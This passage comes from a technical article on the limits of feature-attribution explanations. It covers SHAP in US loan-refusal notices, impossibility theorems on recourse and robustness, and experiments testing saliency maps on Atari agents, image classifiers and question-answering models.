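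One chart in the talk gives a driver's age of 25 a SHAP value of 0.279. This value doesn't show whether the output rises or falls with age, though a regulator might infer that it rises, or that it falls because younger drivers pay more. Sheh also warned about impossible inputs, such as a one-year-old who is six feet tall.

The talk shows that a specialist thought regulators needed the warning, though it doesn't measure how often they misread these charts. Sheh asked the audience whether their opinion of a chart would change if they learned that it came from a memory-based system, which predicts from stored examples, rather than a generalised linear model, a type common in insurance. It should change if they are looking for slopes. A reader who knows the feature averages can recover a generalised linear model's slopes from the bars, on the scale where the model is linear, but the same bars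 from a memory-based system don't even show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction.

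## Attribution scores used to say what change would alter a decision

A person refused a loan may learn even less than a regulator with a SHAP chart, because the lender's letter need only list a few factors. US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. These reasons describe where the application compared badly with others, but applicants may well read them as advice on what to fix before they apply again. Such advice would have to identify recourse, a change the applicant could make that would turn the refusal into an approval.

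### What a refusal notice has to contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for an adverse decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, notes that a lender cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the period was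 too short.

Even so, the CFPB has encouraged people to treat notices as a guide to action. Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) described them as an educational tool that lets consumers understand a refusal and "take steps to improve their credit status".

The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a credit-scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Another uses the average of applicants who only just passed. Suppose a scorecard awards points for three factors and the pass mark is 80:

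| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 43 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 65 | 100 | 81 |

This person lost the most points on debt (20) when compared with all applicants, but on income (13) when compared with those who just passed. Both methods comply with the rule, yet they put different reasons first.

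In a scorecard that adds up points, these differences are exactly the marginal SHAP values of the score, with one of the two groups as the reference data. The commentary does not mention SHAP, but a lender can extend its method to a machine-learning model, which has no separate points for each factor, by computing SHAP values and reporting the factors that lowered the score most.

A reader who has the points and the pass mark can validly treat the scorecard's reasons as advice. Raising the debt points to the average of all applicants adds 20 and brings the total to 85, which passes. Raising the income points to the level of those who just passed adds 13 and brings the total to 78, which still fails. The commentary does not require the lender to print the points or the pass mark.

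The choice of reference data also matters for advice. Someone who matched the just-passed group on every factor would pass, but someone who matched the average applicant might not if the lender refuses most people. Counterfactual SHAP, covered in a later section, goes further by using counterfactual examples as the reference data.

By late 2026 the requirement to give specific reasons was still in force, but the CFPB had withdrawn much of its guidance on applying it to machine learning. In May 2025 the agency withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms, and its website now marks the 2023 circular as archived. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new circular on complex algorithms dated 5 May 2026, but the description matches the withdrawn circular so closely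 that the date may be a mistake.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in April 2026. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the rules on refusal notices. Two organisations sued over the amendments in October, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

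The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The watchdog group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI from 1 January 2027, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). Seeing the data helps an applicant catch a mistake, but it does not show which change would lead to approval.

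### Two lenders with the same explanation

Suppose two lenders check only whether an applicant's debt is high and whether their income is low. The strict lender refuses if either is true, and the lenient lender refuses only if both are. An applicant with both problems applies to each lender and receives two refusals. To explain them with SHAP, take one reference applicant who has neither problem, and write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval:

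| Problems present | Strict lender | Lenient lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 1 | 0 |
| Low income only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

At the strict lender, whichever problem enters first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. At the lenient lender, the problem that enters first adds nothing, and the other adds 1. Each problem enters first in one of the two orders, so each gets a SHAP value of one half at both lenders.

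Now suppose the applicant pays off the debt and applies again. The strict lender still refuses because income is low, but the lenient lender approves. The explanations were identical and correct, but they could not show this difference because averaging over the orders removes the information about whether each problem has its effect alone or only in combination.

With other reference data, the SHAP values can differ between the two lenders. If all four combinations are equally common, each problem gets 1/8 at the strict lender and 3/8 at the lenient one, because the strict lender refuses three quarters of the reference applicants and the lenient lender only a quarter. Both notices would still list debt and income, so the applicant would learn nothing from the difference. The Shapley residual from the previous section doesn't help much either. With the single reference applicant, its length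 is 1/2 for each problem at both lenders, which shows that the problems interact but not how.

SHAP at least picks out factors that matter in this example, but *Explainability is Not a Game* shows that it can miss the only factor that does. The paper describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it is 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, removing honours status changes the prediction from 1 to 0. If the student keeps honours status, changing the other two features has no effect.

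With every combination of feature values equally likely in the reference data, the SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for type of home and −0.5 for field of study. Honours status gets zero because its contributions cancel across the different orders in which features can be added. If it is added first, it lowers the average output from 1.42 to 1, since some students without honours have very high predictions, but if it is added last, it raises the output from 0.5 to 1. The zero doesn't mean that honours status made no difference, since changing it is the only single change that would alter the decision.

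### A theorem about every way of reading the scores

These examples don't show whether a more careful reader could get the answer from the attribution scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many classes of model, no method of reading the scores can be reliable. The result covers what-if questions in general, which ask how the output would change if a feature took another value.

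They treat the problem as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for choosing between two claims. The user wants to know how the output depends on one feature when that feature moves by at most $\delta$ and the others stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Let $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ be the set of models for which the first answer is right, and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ the set for which the second is. The user sees only the attribution $\Phi(f)$ and follows some rule $h$, which turns it into a probability of choosing the second answer. Two numbers measure the quality of the rule:

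$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\bigl[1-h(\Phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}}h(\Phi(f))$$

The symbol inf stands for the lowest value over the set. Specificity is therefore the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity is the same when the second answer is true. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. The theorem is that for every complete and linear attribution method and every rule $h$,

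$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both measures. A user who always gives the first answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Both users reach the limit, so reading the attribution cannot guarantee a better result than guessing.

Completeness, defined in the first section, means that attributions add up to the output minus the average output on the reference data. In the theorem, a method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The model need not be linear. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

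The theorem also needs two conditions on the setting:

- Some of the reference data must have values of the feature more than $\delta$ away from the input's value. This is nearly always true, because the reference data usually cover the whole training set or consist of one distant baseline.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough. For either candidate answer, it must contain models that behave that way within $\delta$ of the input and follow suitable straight-line pieces outside. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition if they use ReLU units, which produce piecewise linear functions. Linear models do not.

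A small example contains the main idea of the proof. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether earning up to £10,000 more would raise their score, and the only reference applicant earns £20,000 more and is otherwise the same. Consider two models whose scores follow straight lines between these points:

| Income compared with the applicant's | £10,000 less | Same | £10,000 more | £20,000 more (reference) |
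|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score in model B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

By completeness, the attribution of income is the applicant's score minus the reference score, which is 0 − 0 = 0 in both models. Yet an extra £10,000 raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. The attributions match because of how the models behave beyond £10,000. If the last stretch of model A had slope $\beta$ per £10,000, the reference score would be $1+\beta$ and the attribution would be $-(1+\beta)$. A suitable slope can therefore produce any attribution without changing the model near the applicant.

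The general proof does the same for any behaviour near the input. Linearity allows the proof to treat one feature at a time, and completeness makes the attribution a difference that can be adjusted by changing the model's behaviour far from the input. Now suppose a rule chooses "falls" with probability $q$ when it receives an attribution of 0. It is right about model A with probability $1-q$ and about model B with probability $q$. Its worst-case scores can be no better than these, so its specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1.

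This applies well beyond lending. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of survival. That conclusion may be true, but it needs evidence other than the Shapley values.

The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can use a gradient to tell whether a feature matters for a small enough change, though how small depends on the model. Gradients also fail for larger changes, as they did for the saturated function in the first section.

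Restricting the possible models can make SHAP values informative again. Suppose the lender guarantees that its score never changes direction as income rises, and uses one reference applicant. Each term in income's SHAP value then compares the score at the applicant's income with the score at the reference income, so all the non-zero terms have the same sign. An applicant who knows that sign and which of the two earns more can work out whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. The guarantee rules out both models in the table. It does not settle the case of the strict and lenient lenders, because reducing debt can never hurt at either one, so the applicant already knows the direction and needs to know whether one change is enough.

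### Simple curves and trained networks

The main objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst model in a large class. A lender's model is trained on real data, and attributions may work well on such models. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem allows this, and they offer two further pieces of evidence.

The first is a family of simple curves, $f(x)=ax^n-x$ with $n\ge 2$, where $a$ is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The family is too small for the theorem to apply. They ask how often the attribution at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution. If the reference data have mean 0 and the average of $X^n$ is $m$, then

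$$\Phi=a(1-m)-1,\qquad f'(1)=na-1$$

The attribution is positive when $a>1/(1-m)$ and the slope is positive when $a>1/n$, so the signs disagree when $a$ lies between these two values. When $m$ is between one half and 1, this range always includes the interval from 0.5 to 2. A standard normal variable falls in that interval about 29% of the time, and it falls in the full range less than half the time because the range contains only positive values. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as an error rate between 25% and 50%.

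For example, with $n=2$, $a=1$ and $m=0.6$, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is +1. Increasing the feature therefore raises the output, although a reader might take the negative attribution to mean the opposite. Across all values of $a$, the attribution has the wrong sign about 30% of the time in this setting.

The proof assumes that the reference data have mean 0. The formal statement omits this condition, and the result fails without it. For example, a single reference value of 0.9 satisfies the stated condition, because 0.9² = 0.81 lies between one half and 1. But for $n=2$ the sign is then wrong for fewer than 1% of the curves, because the reference is so close to the input that the attribution nearly measures the slope. This example is therefore only limited evidence against the reply. Wrong signs can be common on ordinary curves, but how common depends heavily on the reference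 data.

The second piece of evidence comes from experiments on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained ten networks on each, from different random seeds, and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time, in 20 steps, by up to a tenth of its range in either direction.

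They set two tasks:

- In the recourse task, the user has to say whether increasing or decreasing the feature gives the higher average output. The rule predicts "increase" when the attribution is above a threshold.
- In the spurious-feature task, the user has to say whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. The rule predicts "sensitive" when the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold.

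Bilodeau and colleagues repeated each test with 40 thresholds and plotted how often the rule chose the answer correctly against how often it chose it wrongly. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on such a plot, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to that line in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. LIME here added Gaussian noise to the feature values, as C-LIME does, so all three of the more successful methods returned slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues reported similar results for changes of 1% to 50% of the feature's range.

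So training on real data did not make SHAP values a reliable guide to what-if questions, at least when they are read in the obvious way. But SHAP can fail the recourse task for a simpler reason than the one in the theorem. By the linear formula from the previous section, $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, a SHAP value has the opposite sign to the weight whenever the feature is below its average. The rule "positive means increase" is therefore wrong when the feature is below its average and right when it is above, whatever the sign of the weight. With inputs spread evenly around the mean, the rule would do no better than guessing even on a perfectly linear model, so the near-random SHAP results in this task are not evidence that trained networks resemble the models in the proof.

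The two baselines for Integrated Gradients help separate these explanations. One set every feature to zero, which was the mean after rescaling in the tabular data, so it has the same problem as SHAP. The other set every feature to its minimum. No input lies below that baseline, so the attribution's sign would be right for any linear model. The minimum baseline generally performed better, as this explanation predicts, but it was still often close to random guessing. That near-random performance is better evidence against the reply, because the sign of the distance from the baseline can't explain it.

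On balance, the experiments support part of the reply. Gradients sometimes did well on tabular data, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks there were quite simple. Han and colleagues' results on credit data also suggest simple networks, since theirs were only one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression. Dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean might give the right direction in such models, but the experiments did not test this. They also tested only whether a change would raise the output, not whether it would reverse a decision. A lender that wants to give advice would have to check both the direction and the effect on the decision in its own model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, which the section on testing assumptions discusses.

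### Recourse and robustness

People often want explanations to be robust, so that two applicants with almost the same details get almost the same advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method, even one designed to give recourse, can provide both recourse and robustness.

Their definition of recourse is deliberately lenient. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs that a person can reach by moving a distance of at most $\delta$ from $x$ and that give a satisfactory result. An attribution $\varphi(x)$ is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

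$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x)$$

The attribution only has to point towards one satisfactory input. Its length does not matter, and it may be anything where no satisfactory input is within reach. Robustness means that $\varphi$ is continuous, so it never jumps as $x$ changes gradually. The theorem is that for nearly any way of measuring from the model's outputs whether a result is satisfactory, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is robust and also points towards a satisfactory input whenever one is within reach.

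The function $f(x)=x^2$ is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 2. Moving 2 to the left changes the output by $(x-2)^2-x^2=4-4x$, which is at least 1 when $x\le 0.75$. By symmetry, moving 2 to the right works when $x\ge -0.75$. The attribution must therefore be negative to the left of −0.75, where only a move to the left works, and positive to the right of 0.75. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere in between. Zero is not allowed there, because both moves work and zero does not indicate either one.

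Any method that is always continuous must therefore fail to give recourse for some models. SmoothGrad is one such method, and for $x^2$ it returns $2x$, which is 0 at $x=0$ even though moving in either direction would help. Integrated Gradients fails over a much larger region for $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$, when the baseline is 0 and the person wants to lower the output. Its attribution, $e^{-x^2}-1$, is negative and so points left everywhere except at 0. For anyone at $x>\delta$, any move left within reach raises the output.

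Fokkema and colleagues also give an example in which an automated check accepts a photograph if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. For one rejected photograph, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and standard LIME gave every pixel an attribution of zero, and SHAP gave almost imperceptible negative values. The check would have accepted the photograph with a darker background, but changing the photograph in the direction of any of these attribution maps had no effect on the contrast.

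Counterfactual examples have the opposite weakness. The nearest input with a satisfactory result always gives recourse if any is within reach, but a small change in a person's starting point can abruptly change which input is nearest. If a model rejects everything inside a circle, two people on opposite sides of the centre get advice to move in opposite directions, however close together they are.

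The lenders from the earlier example show when such a jump occurs. Suppose they now measure how far income falls short of a threshold and how far debt exceeds one, in comparable units. The lenient lender approves as soon as either gap closes, and applicants can move a total distance of 1.2. An applicant with an income gap of 0.5 and a debt gap of 1.5 can succeed only by raising income, and one with the gaps reversed can succeed only by cutting debt. An applicant halfway between them, with gaps of 1 and 1, can close either gap but would fail by splitting the effort evenly, which would reduce each gap by only about 0.85. Somewhere between the first two applicants, the advice therefore has to jump from raising income to cutting debt.

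The strict lender approves only when both gaps have closed. The advice to close both gaps changes smoothly from one applicant to the next, so recourse and robustness are compatible here. This agrees with another result by Fokkema and colleagues. If the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it, then the direction to the nearest approved input is recourse sensitive and continuous. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a quadratic feature can break it. Fokkema and colleagues expect conflicts between recourse and robustness in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks.

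This robustness theorem covers every attribution method, including gradients and counterfactual examples, but it guarantees a failure only at some inputs. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to complete and linear methods only, at any input that meets its conditions. The main reply is weaker against the robustness theorem, because the lenient lender's simple rule is enough to cause the conflict. Few people are usually exactly tied between two nearest counterfactual examples, but everyone close to a tie has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

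Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness. They also suggest that a method could return several workable directions instead of one, so it would not have to switch abruptly between them. The lenient lender could then tell the applicant to raise income or cut debt, and the strict lender could tell the same applicant to do both.

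## Saliency maps read as predictions of what a changed image would do

An applicant can ask what would happen if their debt fell by £1,000, because debt is a single feature with a name. An image has thousands of features, its pixel values, and few people care what would happen if one pixel changed. They want to know about objects, for example whether a classifier would still detect a bus if something hid its wheels. Saliency maps seem to answer such questions because their bright regions often lie on recognisable objects. The reasoning usually has three steps:

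1. A region of the map is bright.
2. The model therefore relies on the object in that region.
3. The output would therefore differ if the object changed.

Readers conclude from a saliency map that changing a bright region would change the model's output and that changing a dark region would make no difference. But a gradient saliency map shows only how steeply the class score slopes with respect to individual pixel values, with bright regions marking the steep slopes. Predicting the effect of a changed image from those slopes takes four assumptions: that the slope holds over a large change, that the effects of separate pixels add up, that the model can handle the altered image, and that the region stands for the concept the reader has in mind.

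### What the inference assumes

The first assumption is gradient locality, and saturation breaks it. Suppose $x$ measures how strongly an object shows up in an image, the output is $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-10x})$, and the decision changes when the output falls to 0.5. At $x=1$ the output is 0.99995 and the slope is $10f(1-f)\approx0.000454$. A reader who extrapolates this slope would calculate that $x$ must fall by $0.49995/0.000454$, or about 1,100. In fact, a fall of 1 is enough, since $f(0)=0.5$. The error grows quickly as the model becomes more confident:

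| $x$ | Output | Slope | Fall needed, by extrapolation | Fall actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.924 | 0.701 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.0665 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.000454 | about 1,100 | 1 |

One remedy is to take the slope of the score before the final squashing step. Here that score is $10x$, so its slope is 10 everywhere and extrapolation correctly predicts a fall of 1. This doesn't help if the saturation occurs deeper in the network, as it can in language models (discussed in a later section).

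Slopes can even change while a system's behaviour stays the same. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari 2600 games console as a program that provides gradients. The program runs exactly like the original, but when computing gradients it replaces each yes-or-no branch with a smooth gate $\sigma(\alpha z)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as above with a steepness of 1. At $z=0.25$ the gate's slope is about 0.9 if $\alpha=6$ and 0.13 if $\alpha=20$. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't affect what appears on the screen, so the size of the gradient can't reliably measure what a changed input would do.

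The second assumption fails when a model can use one part of an object in place of another. Suppose a bus detector outputs the larger of two readings, 1.0 for the front wheel and 0.9 for the rear wheel. The output's slope is 1 with respect to the front-wheel reading and 0 with respect to the rear, so the map highlights only the front wheel. But hiding the front wheel lowers the output only to 0.9, while hiding both lowers it to 0. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time, would also miss the effect of hiding both wheels.

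The third assumption is that the model's output is still meaningful on images unlike any it has learned from. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) points out that many saliency methods recolour, grey out or blur pixels, and so produce screens that a game could never display. The network's output on such a screen may mean little. Some recent work avoids this problem by making realistic edits. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) alters scenes with an image generator, because blocking out regions is too crude and poor edits leave artefacts that can affect the model.

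Even if the image could be edited perfectly, the reader would still have to decide which property to change. If a map highlights a dog's coat, the model may be responding to the coat's colour, texture or outline. The map doesn't show which, because it would highlight the same region in all three cases. Dyeing the coat would test one of these possibilities, and clipping it would test another.

### Claims about game-playing agents

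Atrey and colleagues investigated how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. From 90 papers, they collected 46 claims, found in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty also explained what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

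One of the three shows how simple a test can be. The researchers suspected that an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to it. The agent did not eat the pellet and carried on as in training. Other claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against that.

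To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues suggest stating which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. They tested three claims of this form on agents for the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used software that let them change the game's state and redraw the screen from it, so the changed images obeyed the game's own drawing rules. For each test they produced three kinds of saliency map: one from gradients, one from blurring small regions, and one from covering whole objects with the background colour.

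In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps often show this tunnel as bright, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should leave it about equally bright. Instead, it became dimmer when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

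This is indirect evidence against the general claim about tunnels, because the test measured the map after the change, not whether the agent sent the ball towards the new tunnel. An agent could aim at tunnels wherever they appear and still produce uneven maps.

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and making it count down from 3,000. They recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

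The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early. However, the score's brightness on the maps varied over time in almost the same way in every version. Changes in brightness and changes in reward were only weakly correlated, with no reported correlation above 0.29 for any of the three kinds of map. The maps correctly highlighted the displayed score, which surprisingly did affect how the agent played, but they could not show which changes to the score would reduce the reward most.

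In saliency maps for the game Amidar, enemies seemed brighter when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the maps made by covering objects showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. The maps made by blurring showed a weak one: all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32). But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the relationship had no consistent direction. A pattern seen in ordinary play may therefore come from something else that changes at the same time.

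These experiments show that plausible explanations drawn from saliency maps can fail a simple test, and hardly any of the 46 published claims had been tested this way. The experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, so they can't show how often such claims fail in general. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses and experiments to test them.

Later work has followed this advice. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency on each object and track the totals through training. These totals alone can't establish that an agent uses an object, so the researchers also test behaviour, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. They report that differences in saliency between agents corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour.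 Comparing agents on the same images is also a safer use of the maps, because if the method favours large or colourful objects, it does so for every agent.

### Bright regions that make no difference

The Atari experiments leave open whether the maps or the interpretations were at fault. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the maps more directly. They asked whether pixels with steeper slopes are more relevant to an image classifier's prediction. Their measure, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of every image by the size of the slope and makes two new data sets, one that keeps only the top $k$ per cent and one that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. All other pixels become zero. They then train a new network on each data set and compare the accuracies:

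$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

A positive value means that the steep pixels carry more information about the class, and a random ranking gives zero on average. For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the values were positive throughout. For a similar network trained on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by slope did no better than ranking them randomly at most values of $k$. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the values were negative whenever $k$ was below 40, so the steepest pixels were less informative than the shallowest.

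DiffROAR's retrained networks show what information the pixels contain, but the original network may not have used that information. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this important weakness and therefore built BlockMNIST, a data set in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has one block with a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and another with a fixed pattern of lines, which carries no information. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

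Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, but their saliency maps highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the pattern, almost every prediction stayed the same, so the third step in the inference failed.

Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the relevant feature appears in other images. When they trained networks on images with the digit always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. A simpler version of the data shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten positions. One of the first five holds +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine hold zero. The model $f=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$ gets every label right, but its slope is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are empty. A linear model cannot avoid this, because its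 slopes are the same for every input. They proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have the same flaw, even though it is flexible enough to avoid it.

The slopes in this example are correct, since writing a 1 into an empty position would raise the output by 1. A slope gives the effect of adding something new there, but the reader mistakes it for how much the present contents matter, which is another what-if question about the same region, with a different answer.

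### Where the reading holds

Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training, like fixing the position of the digit, made the maps reliable. Adversarial training shows a network images with small alterations designed to fool it, until such alterations no longer work. Networks trained this way had positive DiffROAR values on all four benchmarks, and their BlockMNIST maps highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. Stronger adversarial training widened the gap between informative and uninformative pixels. Shah and colleagues left open how this training prevents leakage.

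Ordinary networks can pass such tests too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, combined handwritten digits with simple shapes and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In their examples, gradient maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. They also placed photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side in random order and trained a network to name the object from one of two groups. The map again highlighted only the relevant object. These results seem to conflict with the BlockMNIST results, but Yona and Greenfeld give example maps and no numerical score, so it is hard to know how often their maps were right.

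A saliency map made by covering objects with the background colour can be used to predict the effect of removing them. If covering an enemy changes an agent's action, removing that enemy from the screen will too, because the two images are identical. The map does not show what would happen if the enemy moved or changed colour.

A gradient map measures the slope of the model's output for small changes to single pixels. Yet even for small changes, gradients did little better than guessing on images in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Their theorem also covers maps from Integrated Gradients. A user therefore needs evidence that the slope holds for changes of the size in question.

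### People and highlighted words

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether saliency maps help people with machine-learning experience to predict a model's behaviour. The model detected buses and trains. Participants saw an image, the model's prediction for it, and a copy with a blurred rectangle covering 36% of its area. They then said whether the model's prediction would change for the blurred copy. Each participant answered 12 questions after seeing 32 examples with the correct answers. Some saw saliency maps for the examples only, and others saw them for the test questions as well.

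| Explanation | Accuracy, maps for examples only | Accuracy, maps for examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Artificial "oracle" map | 54.2% | 68.1% |

Grad-CAM makes its map from gradients at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels. None of the differences from the no-map group was statistically significant, but the sample was small, with margins of error of 10 to 12 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the maps.

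Im and colleagues designed the oracle maps to follow simple rules that revealed the answer, and people still did not clearly benefit, so inaccurate maps can't be the whole problem. Maps may also have distracted participants from an easier clue, which was that blurring did not change the model's prediction if the model detected no bus or train in the original image. Among people without maps, 83.3% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

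A computer program can apply a fixed rule to an explanation, so that no person has to interpret it. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, did this for models that answer questions about a text. In one example, a model correctly answered yes when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and Integrated Gradients highlighted the word "documentary" in both descriptions. The model still answered yes when Ye and colleagues replaced either or both of these words with "romance", which suggests that it had not compared them, as a reader might infer from the highlighting.

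They repeated this test on 50 yes-or-no questions, with four versions of the text for each. Their rule added up the attributions of the words that they would later replace and predicted a change of answer if the total exceeded a threshold. They also ran two tests in which they left the original words alone and added a misleading sentence. One used 50 questions that require two steps of reasoning, and the other used 276 questions from an existing set of adversarial examples. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions about whether the model's answers would change:

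| Basis of the prediction | Words replaced | Sentence added, two-step questions | Sentence added, adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common outcome | 52 | 56 | 52 |
| The model's confidence | 64 | 66 | 58 |
| LIME | 72 | 74 | 68 |
| SHAP | 72 | 76 | 66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72 | 72 | 62 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84 | 78 | 70 |

The last method, which Ye and colleagues developed, scores pairs of words instead of single words. It did best when the answer depended on comparing two parts of the text, which separate scores for each word can't represent. Attributions therefore carry some information about realistic changes. The figures are somewhat inflated, though, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same questions. They also found that changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer, and none of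 the attribution methods could indicate this.

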